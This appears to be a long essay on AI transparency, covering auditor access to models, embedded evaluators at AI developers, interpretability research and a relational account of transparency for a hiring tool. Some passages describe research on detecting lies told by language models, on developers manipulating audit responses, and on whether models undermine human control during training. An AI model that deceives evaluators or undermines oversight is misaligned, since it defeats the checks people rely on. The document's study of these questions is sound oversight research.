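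Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue against testing only the final version of a model shortly before release. The break-in happened much earlier, during development. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing still holds.

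In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had started work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams.

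OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo Research, on November 16. Under Apollo Research's agreement, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed that they may publicly explain the limits of their work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research describes its access as "scoped", which supports that criticism, at least for this first phase.

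All of these arrangements require the developer's consent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who test models on their own initiative risk losing access or receiving legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing. Brundage and colleagues support one limited to evaluators who follow established best practices.

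### How much access does an audit need?

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, which doesn't expose the developer's algorithms or data. The same audit works on systems with different designs and remains usable if the developer changes how it trains the model. It is relatively cheap, so auditors can repeat it often. They can also run it before release or on hypothetical cases. Cen and Alur also consider the evidence more conclusive. If an auditor submits a loan application and the system refuses it, the system clearly made that refusal, whereas people can argue about what a line of code or a training record implies.

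They propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that a lender treats two groups equally, and rejects it only if the evidence would be unlikely were it true. Suppose an auditor submits applications from equally qualified people in both groups, and the model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other. With 100 applications from each group, the standard error of the difference is

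√(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.07

The 10-point gap is then about 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. With 400 from each group, the standard error is 0.035, so the same gap is about 2.9 standard errors and the auditor can reject the presumption. This requires more queries, but no access to the model's internals.

Casper and colleagues object to relying on black-box audits for several reasons. A model can receive too many inputs for anyone to test them all. Auditors can't examine the model separately from the filters around it, and if they find a failure, they learn little about how to fix it. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to the test cases without correcting the underlying flaw.

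A test that finds no failures can give little reassurance. If 3,000 randomly chosen queries produce no failures, an auditor can be 95% confident that the model fails on less than about 0.1% of such queries. For a service that answers 10 million queries a day, this could still mean nearly 10,000 failures a day. Random queries are also very unlikely to uncover a failure that only one unusual phrase triggers.

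The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that black-box access is sometimes insufficient because, for example, it can't reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed best practice. But they think full access to a system's development is often unnecessary, since an audit that many companies can use can't be tailored to the details of each one. Casper and colleagues worry more that a weak audit could increase trust in a system that doesn't deserve it.

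Cen returned to the question in 2026 and, with Goyal and Ho, measured how much access helps. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three auditing tasks. They varied each probe's size, the number of queries it could use and how much of the audited model's internals it received.

In one task, the probes estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1, for each of 1,650 small models. Among moderately large probes, using more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This fits the loan example, since the difference depends only on the model's outputs.

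In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by how often they rated a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes that received only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored about 0.5, however many queries they used. Adding the model's raw score raised detection scores by 0.08 on average, and adding its three internal layers raised them by about another 0.11.

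This weakens one of Cen and Alur's arguments. Black-box evidence is conclusive only if the answers come from the system that the developer will deploy, and an auditor who sees only the answers may be unable to check that they do. Some access to internals or to the developer's records is therefore useful even when the audit concerns outputs.

The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight large language models. Probes given 3,000 examples but no internal layers reached 0.90 on the same kind of score. Probes given only 100 examples and one internal layer did slightly better, at 0.92, and those given 3,000 examples and one layer reached 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing on average, although they continued to help for one model, Mistral.

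But these probes were trained on models that were following instructions to deceive. On other kinds of lies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data, and for one kind some probes did no better than guessing. Access to internals helped most with lies like those the auditors already had examples of, and in a real audit there is no guarantee that the lies will resemble the examples. The experiments tested particular probes, so better methods might get more out of the same access. Even so, the results make it hard to defend either black-box or white-box access as the right standard for every audit.

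### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues propose a system of *frontier AI auditing*, in which independent experts with deep, secure access to non-public information verify developers' claims about safety and security. The auditors would examine each developer as well as its models, including how it uses AI internally, protects its weights and makes decisions about safety. Brundage and colleagues reserve the word "transparency" for what a developer makes public, and argue that public information alone can't justify trust, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

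The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues describe how much confidence an audit supports, whereas AL1 to AL3 describe what an evaluator receives. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and a broader assessment of the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and they consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. They count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

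Access is only one of the conditions Brundage and colleagues set. An auditor who depends on a company for fees or future invitations may hesitate to criticise it, as Enron's accounting failures illustrated. Findings can also go out of date within days when a company updates its system, so Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

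### Open weights and open source

A developer that releases a model's weights gives everyone white-box access. Anyone with suitable hardware can study the activations, compute gradients and fine-tune the model without asking permission, and the developer has no right to edit the results. Goyal and colleagues could run their lie-detection experiments because the weights of all four language models were public. Mozilla estimates that open models trail closed ones by about four months in the length of tasks they can complete, so researchers can examine models fairly close to the frontier.

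Open weights don't make a model open source, although people often use the terms interchangeably. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (Sapkota, Raza and Karkee, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose developer released the weights and some code under a permissive licence but not the training data. Even the paper says in one passage that Meta's Llama fits the open-source approach and in another calls it a prime example of an open-weight model.

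The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers don't always have to release the data itself, which may be private or under copyright. None of the 16 releases in Mozilla's review met the data requirement. The relevant standard for this finding is the AI definition, although Mozilla's page lists the Initiative's ten criteria for software beneath it, which don't mention training data.

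An open-weight model can therefore lack much of the outside-the-box information that an auditor needs. Without the training data, an auditor can show that a model is biased but may not be able to tell whether the bias came from the choice of sources or a later filter. An auditor also can't learn from the weights how a company runs its own service, including which filters it adds and how it responds to misuse. Whether anyone can understand a model from its weights is a separate question.

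### Security, trade secrets and the replies

Companies object to deeper access mainly because information could leak. Someone who stole the weights could use the model without its safeguards. Output probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and an evaluator who works with several companies might carry know-how from one to another. Black-box access carries some of these risks too. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to extract training data and to build imitations of leading models. Companies therefore need to assess how much risk deeper access adds and whether they can control it.

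Under *structured access*, the developer keeps a model's weights on its own servers and offers an interface through which auditors can run approved kinds of analysis. In one proposal that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors develop their tests on a mock model with mock data, and the developer then runs the finished tests on the real ones. Such interfaces are difficult to design because, although releasing a small part of the weights may be harmless, some combinations of weights and activations could allow an auditor to reconstruct the rest. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes when a developer considers a request too risky.

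The developer can also bring auditors to a secure site to work on company devices in supervised rooms, so nobody has to send passwords or sensitive files over the internet. The International Atomic Energy Agency does something similar in nuclear facilities, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues concede that people on site may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work. They recommend keeping evaluators away from unrelated operations and checking what they take out of the building.

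Legal duties can cover what physical controls miss, especially what people remember. Contracts can require confidentiality, and rules can restrict where evaluators work next. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator could pose less risk to trade secrets than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

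These replies are persuasive about what companies could do, since banks and nuclear operators already admit inspectors. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports solid academic agreement that deeper access allows more scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible. It also notes that companies have put in place less of this infrastructure than is possible.

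Security measures don't address companies' fear of what evaluators might find. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and people suing an AI company could likewise obtain an evaluator's records. As long as assessments remain voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will largely have to bear the risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass a company would offer little assurance.

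Deeper access can also leave evaluators unable to publish some of what they see. In November 2026, METR used a private version of an Anthropic risk report and other internal data to check the company's conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), released the same day, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

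Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from both documents. The terms it announced in October for METR's embedded team give it narrower rights. According to Сизов, Anthropic can't veto publication and can demand redactions only in preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR can also say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Readers still can't check the redacted evidence, but they can learn that an independent evaluator saw it and whether the evaluator objected to its removal.

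## Transparency as human comprehension of the system

An auditor can have all of a model's weights and still be unable to explain how it reaches its outputs. If transparency means comprehension, such a model is opaque, however much its developer has published or let others inspect. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) describes transparency in this sense as the opposite of a black box and links it to understanding a model's mechanism.

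The case for this definition is that people usually want disclosure and access in order to understand the system. Test results cover only the cases someone thought to test, but an auditor who understands why the lender's model refuses people can also work out which future applicants it will refuse, and whether it will do so for a bad reason.

The definition has to specify who must understand the system. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, considers only the opacity that skilled and knowledgeable people face, and leaves aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training. Her question is therefore whether anyone can understand the system.

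### The whole model, its parts and its training

Lipton separates three things that a person might understand about a model. *Simulatability* concerns the whole model and requires that a person be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time, as they can with the lender's formula. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but human cognition is so limited that people's standards can differ by only a few orders of magnitude.

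*Decomposability* means that each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, should have an intuitive explanation. A decision tree, for example, reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no questions, one of which might be whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150. A model fails this standard if the reader cannot tell what its inputs represent, as with a column that a data supplier labels only "factor 17".

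Lipton warns against accepting decomposability blindly, because a weight can seem intuitive and still mislead. In his example, a model of flu risk may give vaccination a positive or negative weight, depending on whether its other inputs include old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. Some invented figures for 2,000 people show how this happens.

| | Vaccinated people | Of whom caught flu | Unvaccinated people | Of whom caught flu |
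|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Younger | 200 | 4 (2%) | 800 | 32 (4%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) | 1,000 | 72 (7.2%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in both age groups. But a linear model with vaccination as its only input gives it a coefficient of +1.2 percentage points, the difference between the flu rates of vaccinated people (8.4%) and unvaccinated people (7.2%). Adding age group as a second input changes the coefficient to −6 points, midway between the 10-point reduction among older people and the 2-point reduction among younger people. The first coefficient partly reflects age, because older people in this example are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. Both coefficients are correct for their own models. A reader can understand the first model's arithmetic and still misinterpret its coefficient as showing that vaccines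 cause flu.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, even on new data, as long as no input is redundant. Two engineers who train such a model on the same data will therefore get the same coefficients. Training a neural network usually starts from random weights, and two runs can end with quite different ones. Lipton wrote in 2016 that researchers did not understand why these training methods worked so well and could not guarantee that they would work on a new problem.

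A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with a million inputs has a well-understood training procedure, but no one could work through the model by hand. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods and assigns each to the property it mainly offers. It places decision trees under simulatability, linear regression under decomposability, and *k*-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, under algorithmic transparency. Because interpretability depends partly on subjective judgement, the study relies on measurable stand-ins such as the size of a tree.

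### Size matters more than the type of model

Lipton argues that a linear model with enough inputs, or a deep enough decision tree, can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He therefore rejects the common assumption that linear models and decision trees are interpretable and neural networks are not.

Suppose a linear model scores loan applications by the words in a covering letter, with a separate weight for each of 5,000 words. Someone who needed ten seconds for each weight would take almost 14 hours to check one score. Now compare a very small neural network that uses only income (in thousands) and debt ratio:

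*a* = max(0, 0.04 × income − 1)

*b* = max(0, 10 × debt ratio − 2)

score = *a* − *b* − 0.5

The lender approves the loan if the score is zero or more. For the applicant with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.3, *a* and *b* are both 1, so the score is −0.5 and the lender refuses. At a debt ratio of 0.2, *b* falls to 0, the score rises to 0.5 and the lender approves. A person can do this calculation in a minute and can also see that debt makes no difference until the ratio passes 0.2.

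A person may be able to follow one prediction of a decision tree without being able to grasp the whole model. A tree 20 yes-or-no questions deep can have 2²⁰ endpoints, or about a million, but each applicant passes through only 20 questions. Lipton suggests that simulatability may therefore come in two forms, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed for one prediction.

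*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) discusses the use of such trees in HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict whether people they had arrested would reoffend. HART contained nearly 4.5 million decision points across hundreds of trees, far too many for a person to search for an explanation. Lipton's argument doesn't show that large neural networks are comprehensible, however, since they are much bigger than HART.

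Creel thinks that following a calculation from one input to one output is too weak a test. Some programs have a few simple paths, such as one that immediately produces an error message, and tracing one of these reveals little about the rest of the program. She acknowledges that Lipton may have meant following every path. But the number of possible inputs can be unlimited, so a person who wants to understand the program needs to know how its parts fit together.

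### Algorithm, code and run

Creel instead divides knowledge of a computer system into three forms. *Functional transparency* is knowing the algorithm, meaning the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used.

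In the loan example, someone might know the formula but not know that the program rounds debt ratios to the nearest tenth. Because of the rounding, an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 0.24 would get a loan that they would not get under the formula alone. Someone who knew both the formula and the code might still not know that this applicant's file contained another person's debts.

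Scientists can have functional transparency without structural transparency. Researchers on the Dark Energy Survey, an astronomy project, ran the same mathematical model in two standard software packages. They knew what both programs were supposed to calculate, but they had to compare the results to discover coding errors that other cosmologists had missed.

Neural networks tend to have the opposite problem. A person with the weights can trace how a small network classifies an image but may be unable to state the rule it has learned, as with Burrell's digit-recognising network. Conventional software can also lack functional transparency. Climate modellers join many smaller models and add local fixes, known as kludges, that make the program work but have no scientific rationale. A programmer can read every kludge and still not know what algorithm the whole program follows.

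Someone who fully understands a system's algorithm and code may still be unable to explain a particular run. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the data from balloon-borne telescopes, so engineers use hardware that detects and repairs the changes. Knowing the algorithm and code can also be insufficient to explain scores that predict reoffending from a person's previous arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores will reflect that bias, and a defendant would have to examine the data to discover it. An investigator with good records of the data and hardware might find either problem without understanding the algorithm.

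Creel argues that because a system can have one of the three forms of transparency without the others, people who can't have all three should seek the form their task requires. This makes comprehension a more practical goal, but it still depends on who is trying to understand the system. *Transparency as Answerability* sets aside whether the recipient can understand an available answer, while anyone who makes comprehension the standard has to check that the recipient can.

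### Testing whether someone understands

The most direct test of whether a person understands a system is to show them new cases and ask what it will do. Their score should be compared with a baseline. If a model approved 16 of 20 loan applications, a loan officer who predicts 17 of the decisions correctly has done barely better than someone who says "approve" every time and gets 16 right.

A rule of thumb can produce excellent predictions. Creel mentions the economist Ray Fair's 1978 election model, in which a strong economy usually leads to the governing party's re-election. The correlation is fairly robust, but someone who knows only the correlation can't explain how the economy affects votes.

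What-if questions are harder to answer by rule of thumb. A tester could ask what the loan formula would do if an applicant's income rose by 10 and their debt ratio by 0.1. The log-odds would fall slightly, because +0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1. The correct answer to such a question is what the model would predict, even if the model is wrong about the world. In the flu example, changing "unvaccinated" to "vaccinated" raises the risk predicted by the model without age, although the vaccine protects people. To understand that model, a person has to know that its prediction would move in the wrong direction.

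People can also show that they understand a system by finding its errors. Lipton recounts a case in which a model for pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the data did die less often, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have given these patients less of the treatment that had kept them alive. A doctor who could read the model might have noticed the problem, but an accuracy test on past patients would not have exposed it, since the pattern in the data was real.

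*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) discusses two more demanding tests of understanding. The first, proposed by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, is whether people can fix a broken system. The second, for a single component, is whether they can describe its inputs, outputs and workings accurately enough that an artificial replacement built from the description would do the same job. A person could pass a prediction test and fail both of these, so a claim that people "understand" a model means little unless it specifies which test they passed.

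### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Full access to a system is enough for comprehension only if researchers with complete data on it can work out how it operates. Jonas and Kording tested this on the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They chose a microprocessor because engineers already know what a correct explanation looks like. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out using an arithmetic unit and small stores called registers. These parts are made of simpler circuits, which are made of transistors.

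Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors. A simulation based on this map recorded the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip starting up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated the games as an animal's "behaviours". They then applied standard methods from neuroscience.

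One method was to disable transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of damage to parts of a brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were necessary for some games but not others. A researcher who concluded from this that the chip has a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be badly wrong, because transistors perform basic operations, such as helping to add two numbers, and one game happens to need an operation during start-up that another doesn't.

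Other methods were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on at rates closely related to the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording examined had any direct role in setting that brightness. They also used a statistical method to infer which areas of the chip influence one another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but when the chip was running Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

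The most successful analysis summarised the activity of all the transistors in six underlying patterns. Some of the patterns matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. These are real features of the design, but Jonas and Kording could recognise them only because they already knew the design. They concluded that the results fell well short of a satisfying understanding.

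The study has important limits. Jonas and Kording deliberately applied common methods fairly naively, and newer methods might do better. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games for a reasonable time, so the study covered only a narrow range of the chip's activity. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Brains also differ from processors in many ways, so a method that fails on a chip might still work on a brain.

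Even so, complete data is not sufficient for understanding a system. The data was good enough to simulate the chip perfectly, but the methods did not reveal how it works. People are capable of understanding such a chip, since engineering students regularly learn how processors work. They learn from a description in terms of instructions, registers and adders, which engineers had before they built the chip. Nobody has such a description of a trained neural network, because the training program sets the weights without anyone specifying the steps the network follows.

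A complex system may still have a simple description. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) includes an artificial network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so a researcher could describe that activity at each moment with six numbers instead of 5,000. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related effect called grokking, in which a model that has long seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly starts to handle new ones. Its internal complexity typically falls at the same time. The model seems to replace memorised examples with a more compact rule, which researchers might be able to identify.

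### What researchers have found inside large models

Interpretability researchers at AI companies are in much the same position as Jonas and Kording. They have the model's weights, can record every activation, and can change any part of the model and run it again. In March 2025 a team at Anthropic published two papers on a method for tracing how a language model produces its next word. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024.

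Single neurons in a language model are hard to interpret because each tends to play several unrelated roles. The team therefore trained a *replacement model* to imitate much of the original, using up to 30 million components called *features*. Only a small number of features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or rhyming. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influence which others, remove the less important features, and group the rest by meaning. They then test this explanation by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

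One prompt asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then the capital of Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation thus passed a what-if test of the model's internal workings, but it was incomplete because the graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Jonas and Kording had less success disabling transistors, which showed them which parts a game needed but not what those parts did.

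In another case, Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active before the second line began, and suppressing the "rabbit" features led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". So the model had in some sense planned its rhyme. The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

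The two papers give several figures for how much the method explains.

| What the researchers measured | Result | Main qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for which the graphs gave satisfying insight into Claude 3.5 Haiku | About 25% | The researchers judged this themselves, and even the successes covered a small fraction of the model's mechanisms |
| Prompts on which a replacement model chose the same next token as the original, a small 18-layer research model | 50% | The test left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with high confidence |
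| Loss from simplifying the graphs | Ten times fewer components, with 20% less of the behaviour explained | A simplified graph can still have hundreds of components and tens of thousands of connections |

Combining these into a single percentage of the model that people understand would be a mistake, because they measure different things, partly on different models. A replacement model can also produce the same output as the original through a different mechanism. When the researchers study a particular prompt, they add correction terms that make the two models' outputs identical. Nobody can interpret those corrections, so a perfect match in this case isn't evidence that people understand the model.

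The method also does not explain *attention*, a major part of how language models work. Attention determines which earlier words a model draws on at each point, and the researchers copy its patterns from the original model. In one example, a model completed the acronym of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", but the word "National" had almost no role in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affected the attention patterns, where their method could not trace it.

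These gaps matter for safety because, as Lindsey and colleagues warn, their method would very likely miss important problems. A search that finds nothing wrong is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe. The figures date from March 2025 and show what one method achieved on particular models, not the most that anyone can achieve. Lindsey and colleagues expected to replace the method with a better one.

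In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) address the narrower question of how well part of a language model can approximate the output of the whole. Across a variety of models, they found that the computation has two distinct phases, and that a small part, mostly in the early layers, can partly reconstruct the output. This could help researchers decide where to look, but identifying the components that matter does not explain what they do, as the transistor experiment showed. The probes that Goyal and colleagues used to detect lies have the same limitation, because they can detect a pattern associated with lying without explaining how the model produces the lie.

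*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* says that mechanistic interpretability has many intriguing results but little agreement on its basic framework. White-box access has clearly helped, since researchers using prompts alone could not have replaced Texas with California inside a model and known which step had changed. So far, though, researchers understand only selected steps on selected prompts.

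### A standard that no frontier model meets

If a model is transparent only when its developer understands it, every frontier model is opaque. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in which he wrote that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". Critics can object that a standard everyone fails is useless for comparing companies. IBM discloses far more than xAI, which matters to customers and regulators, but neither company can fully explain its models.

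One answer is that the conclusion is true. A definition of transparency shouldn't become easier to satisfy because the technology has become harder to understand, and hiding the problem would benefit the companies that have it. Comprehension also comes in degrees. Researchers can explain the Dallas answer much better than most other answers, and someone can use Creel's three forms to report which kinds of knowledge they have and which they lack. But treating comprehension this way changes the standard from a pass mark to a scale, and there is no agreed way to measure where a large model falls on it.

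Developers also don't need a frontier model for every task. Lipton notes that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, used logistic regression for its credit models and cited interpretability as a reason. Billa and colleagues cite earlier research on one family of interpretable models that found strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Their own results suggest that simplicity has a different drawback, since methods that explicitly search for small models took significantly longer to train. These findings concern data in tables, such as incomes and debts. They are little help to someone who wants a system that can write software or hold a conversation, because no simple model comes close to a frontier model at those tasks.

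### Do human decision-makers meet it?

Another objection is that people are opaque too. Lipton observes that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but those reasons are unlikely to describe what happened in the judge's brain.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. People often don't know why they made a decision, and they can invent a justification without realising it. A loan officer might reject an applicant partly because of their clothes, then sincerely cite the applicant's debts. Expertise may not solve the problem, since research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly.

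Zerilli and colleagues propose asking for the same type of explanation from people and algorithms. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining behaviour by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. People usually explain one another's behaviour in the last way, for example by saying that Mary stayed at home because she is saving for a house, without describing her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think an algorithm's explanation should likewise identify the factors that mattered, such as a driver's age and experience in a prediction about accidents, without describing its internal design.

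Zerilli and colleagues are particularly critical of a 2018 report by a UK House of Lords committee. The committee opposed using AI for decisions that substantially affect people's lives unless the system could give a full and satisfactory explanation, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues argue that this could exclude the most accurate systems from the areas where they would do the most good, while leaving decisions to people who can't meet the same standard.

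People may overestimate how well they understand one another. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports on research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who attribute the greater concern about algorithms to a mistaken belief that we understand how humans make decisions.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* divides the double standard argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, people are wrong to want opaque AI to be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise with good reason, since both AI and human decision-makers could be too opaque. Human sentencing, for example, may be too opaque if judges often can't identify the real reasons for their sentences.

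Explanations in terms of beliefs can also leave out what people most need to know. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led automatic software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high would leave out what investigators needed to know, which is that it relied on a single sensor. Some neural networks may not be explainable in terms of beliefs at all. An image classifier might depend on a combination of pixel values that matches no human concept, and calling that combination the classifier's "reason" would not help people understand it.

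There are also practical reasons to expect more of machines than of people. Developers can sometimes choose a simpler model, but no one can choose how a judge's mind works. Researchers can rerun a model with one input changed, or suppress a single feature, as they did with the Texas feature. A single model may also make millions of decisions, so one hidden flaw can affect far more people than one loan officer's prejudice.

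It also matters whether a model's mistakes are familiar to people. Lipton suggests that people lose nothing by handing a task to a model that tends to make mistakes on the same cases as humans, but may have reason to keep supervising one that fails where humans succeed. Image classifiers, for instance, have misidentified pictures after changes too small for a person to see. A bank manager has a fair idea of when a tired loan officer will make mistakes, but lacks that intuition about a neural network.

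## Transparency as answers to a particular audience's questions

On the relational view, a lending model can be transparent only to a particular audience about a particular question, such as to a rejected applicant about the reason for the refusal. In 2018, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticised calls for transparency that specify neither an audience nor a question. *Transparency as Answerability*, by Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, has since defined the idea formally: a system is transparent to people in a given role to the degree that its structure can answer their legitimate questions, meaning those they need answered to exercise their rights or meet their responsibilities.

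### A hiring process as a network

Brännström and colleagues developed their account alongside an assessment of an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The researchers examined documents and spent more than ten hours interviewing the tool's provider and the municipality's recruiters, hiring managers and technical staff. They then drew both the tool and the municipality's existing hiring process as *information networks*.

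An information network consists of *sites*, which hold information, and *channels*, which turn the information at some sites into information at others. A CV, a score and a shortlist are all sites. A recruiter reading a CV is a channel, and so is a scoring program. In symbols, a network is

*N* = ⟨*S*, *C*, ≥⟩

where *S* is the set of sites, *C* the set of channels, and ≥ an ordering that makes every channel run from earlier sites to later ones, so the network has no loops.

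The diagram includes both people and software because a candidate who asks "Why was I rejected?" is asking about the whole hiring process. For senior posts, the municipality's recruiter and hiring manager each scored CVs on a four-grade scale. They agreed on a shortlist at a meeting, and used personality tests, interviews and reference checks before the hiring manager made the final choice.

Diagrams can show the same process in more or less detail. A single channel from "candidates" to "ranked candidates" shows what the tool does, and dividing that channel into filtering, interviewing and scoring shows how. Brännström and colleagues call the more detailed network a *refinement* of the simpler one.

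### When a question has an answer

The treatment of questions comes from inquisitive semantics, a theory that defines a question by the information that would resolve it. Each possible answer corresponds to a set of networks, namely all those in which that answer is true. A question is therefore a collection of alternatives *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on. What a person knows is also a set, *K*, containing every network that could still describe the real system. The person can answer the question fully when

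*K* ⊆ *A*ᵢ for exactly one *i*

A person has a complete answer when every possibility they still consider open, the set *K*, gives the same answer. If *K* rules out some alternatives but leaves several open, the person has a partial answer. If *K* lies outside all the alternatives, the question rests on a false assumption.

The recruitment tool illustrates each case. "Does the tool use CVs in scoring?" has a clear answer, because the provider designed the tool without any path from the CV to the score. A candidate who asks "Which part of my CV lowered my AI score?" assumes such a path exists, so the only useful reply is to correct the assumption. "Is the scoring automatic?" can only be answered with a list of possibilities, because the tool has three automatic scoring methods and also sends a minority of candidates to human evaluators. The network includes both routes but doesn't show which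 one a particular candidate took.

Answering a question about one candidate requires a *trace*, a record of the information at every site during one run of the process.

### What a rejected candidate can find out

Having the answer somewhere in the system doesn't help a candidate who can't reach it. Brännström and colleagues therefore define a role as

*R* = ⟨*Q*ᴿ, *S*ᴿ, *V*ᴿ⟩

*Q*ᴿ contains the role's legitimate questions. *S*ᴿ is what people in the role know about the system's structure, for example from documentation, and *V*ᴿ is the values they can read from actual runs, for example in logs or on a screen. They need to know the structure to interpret the values, but they cannot learn the values of a particular run from the structure.

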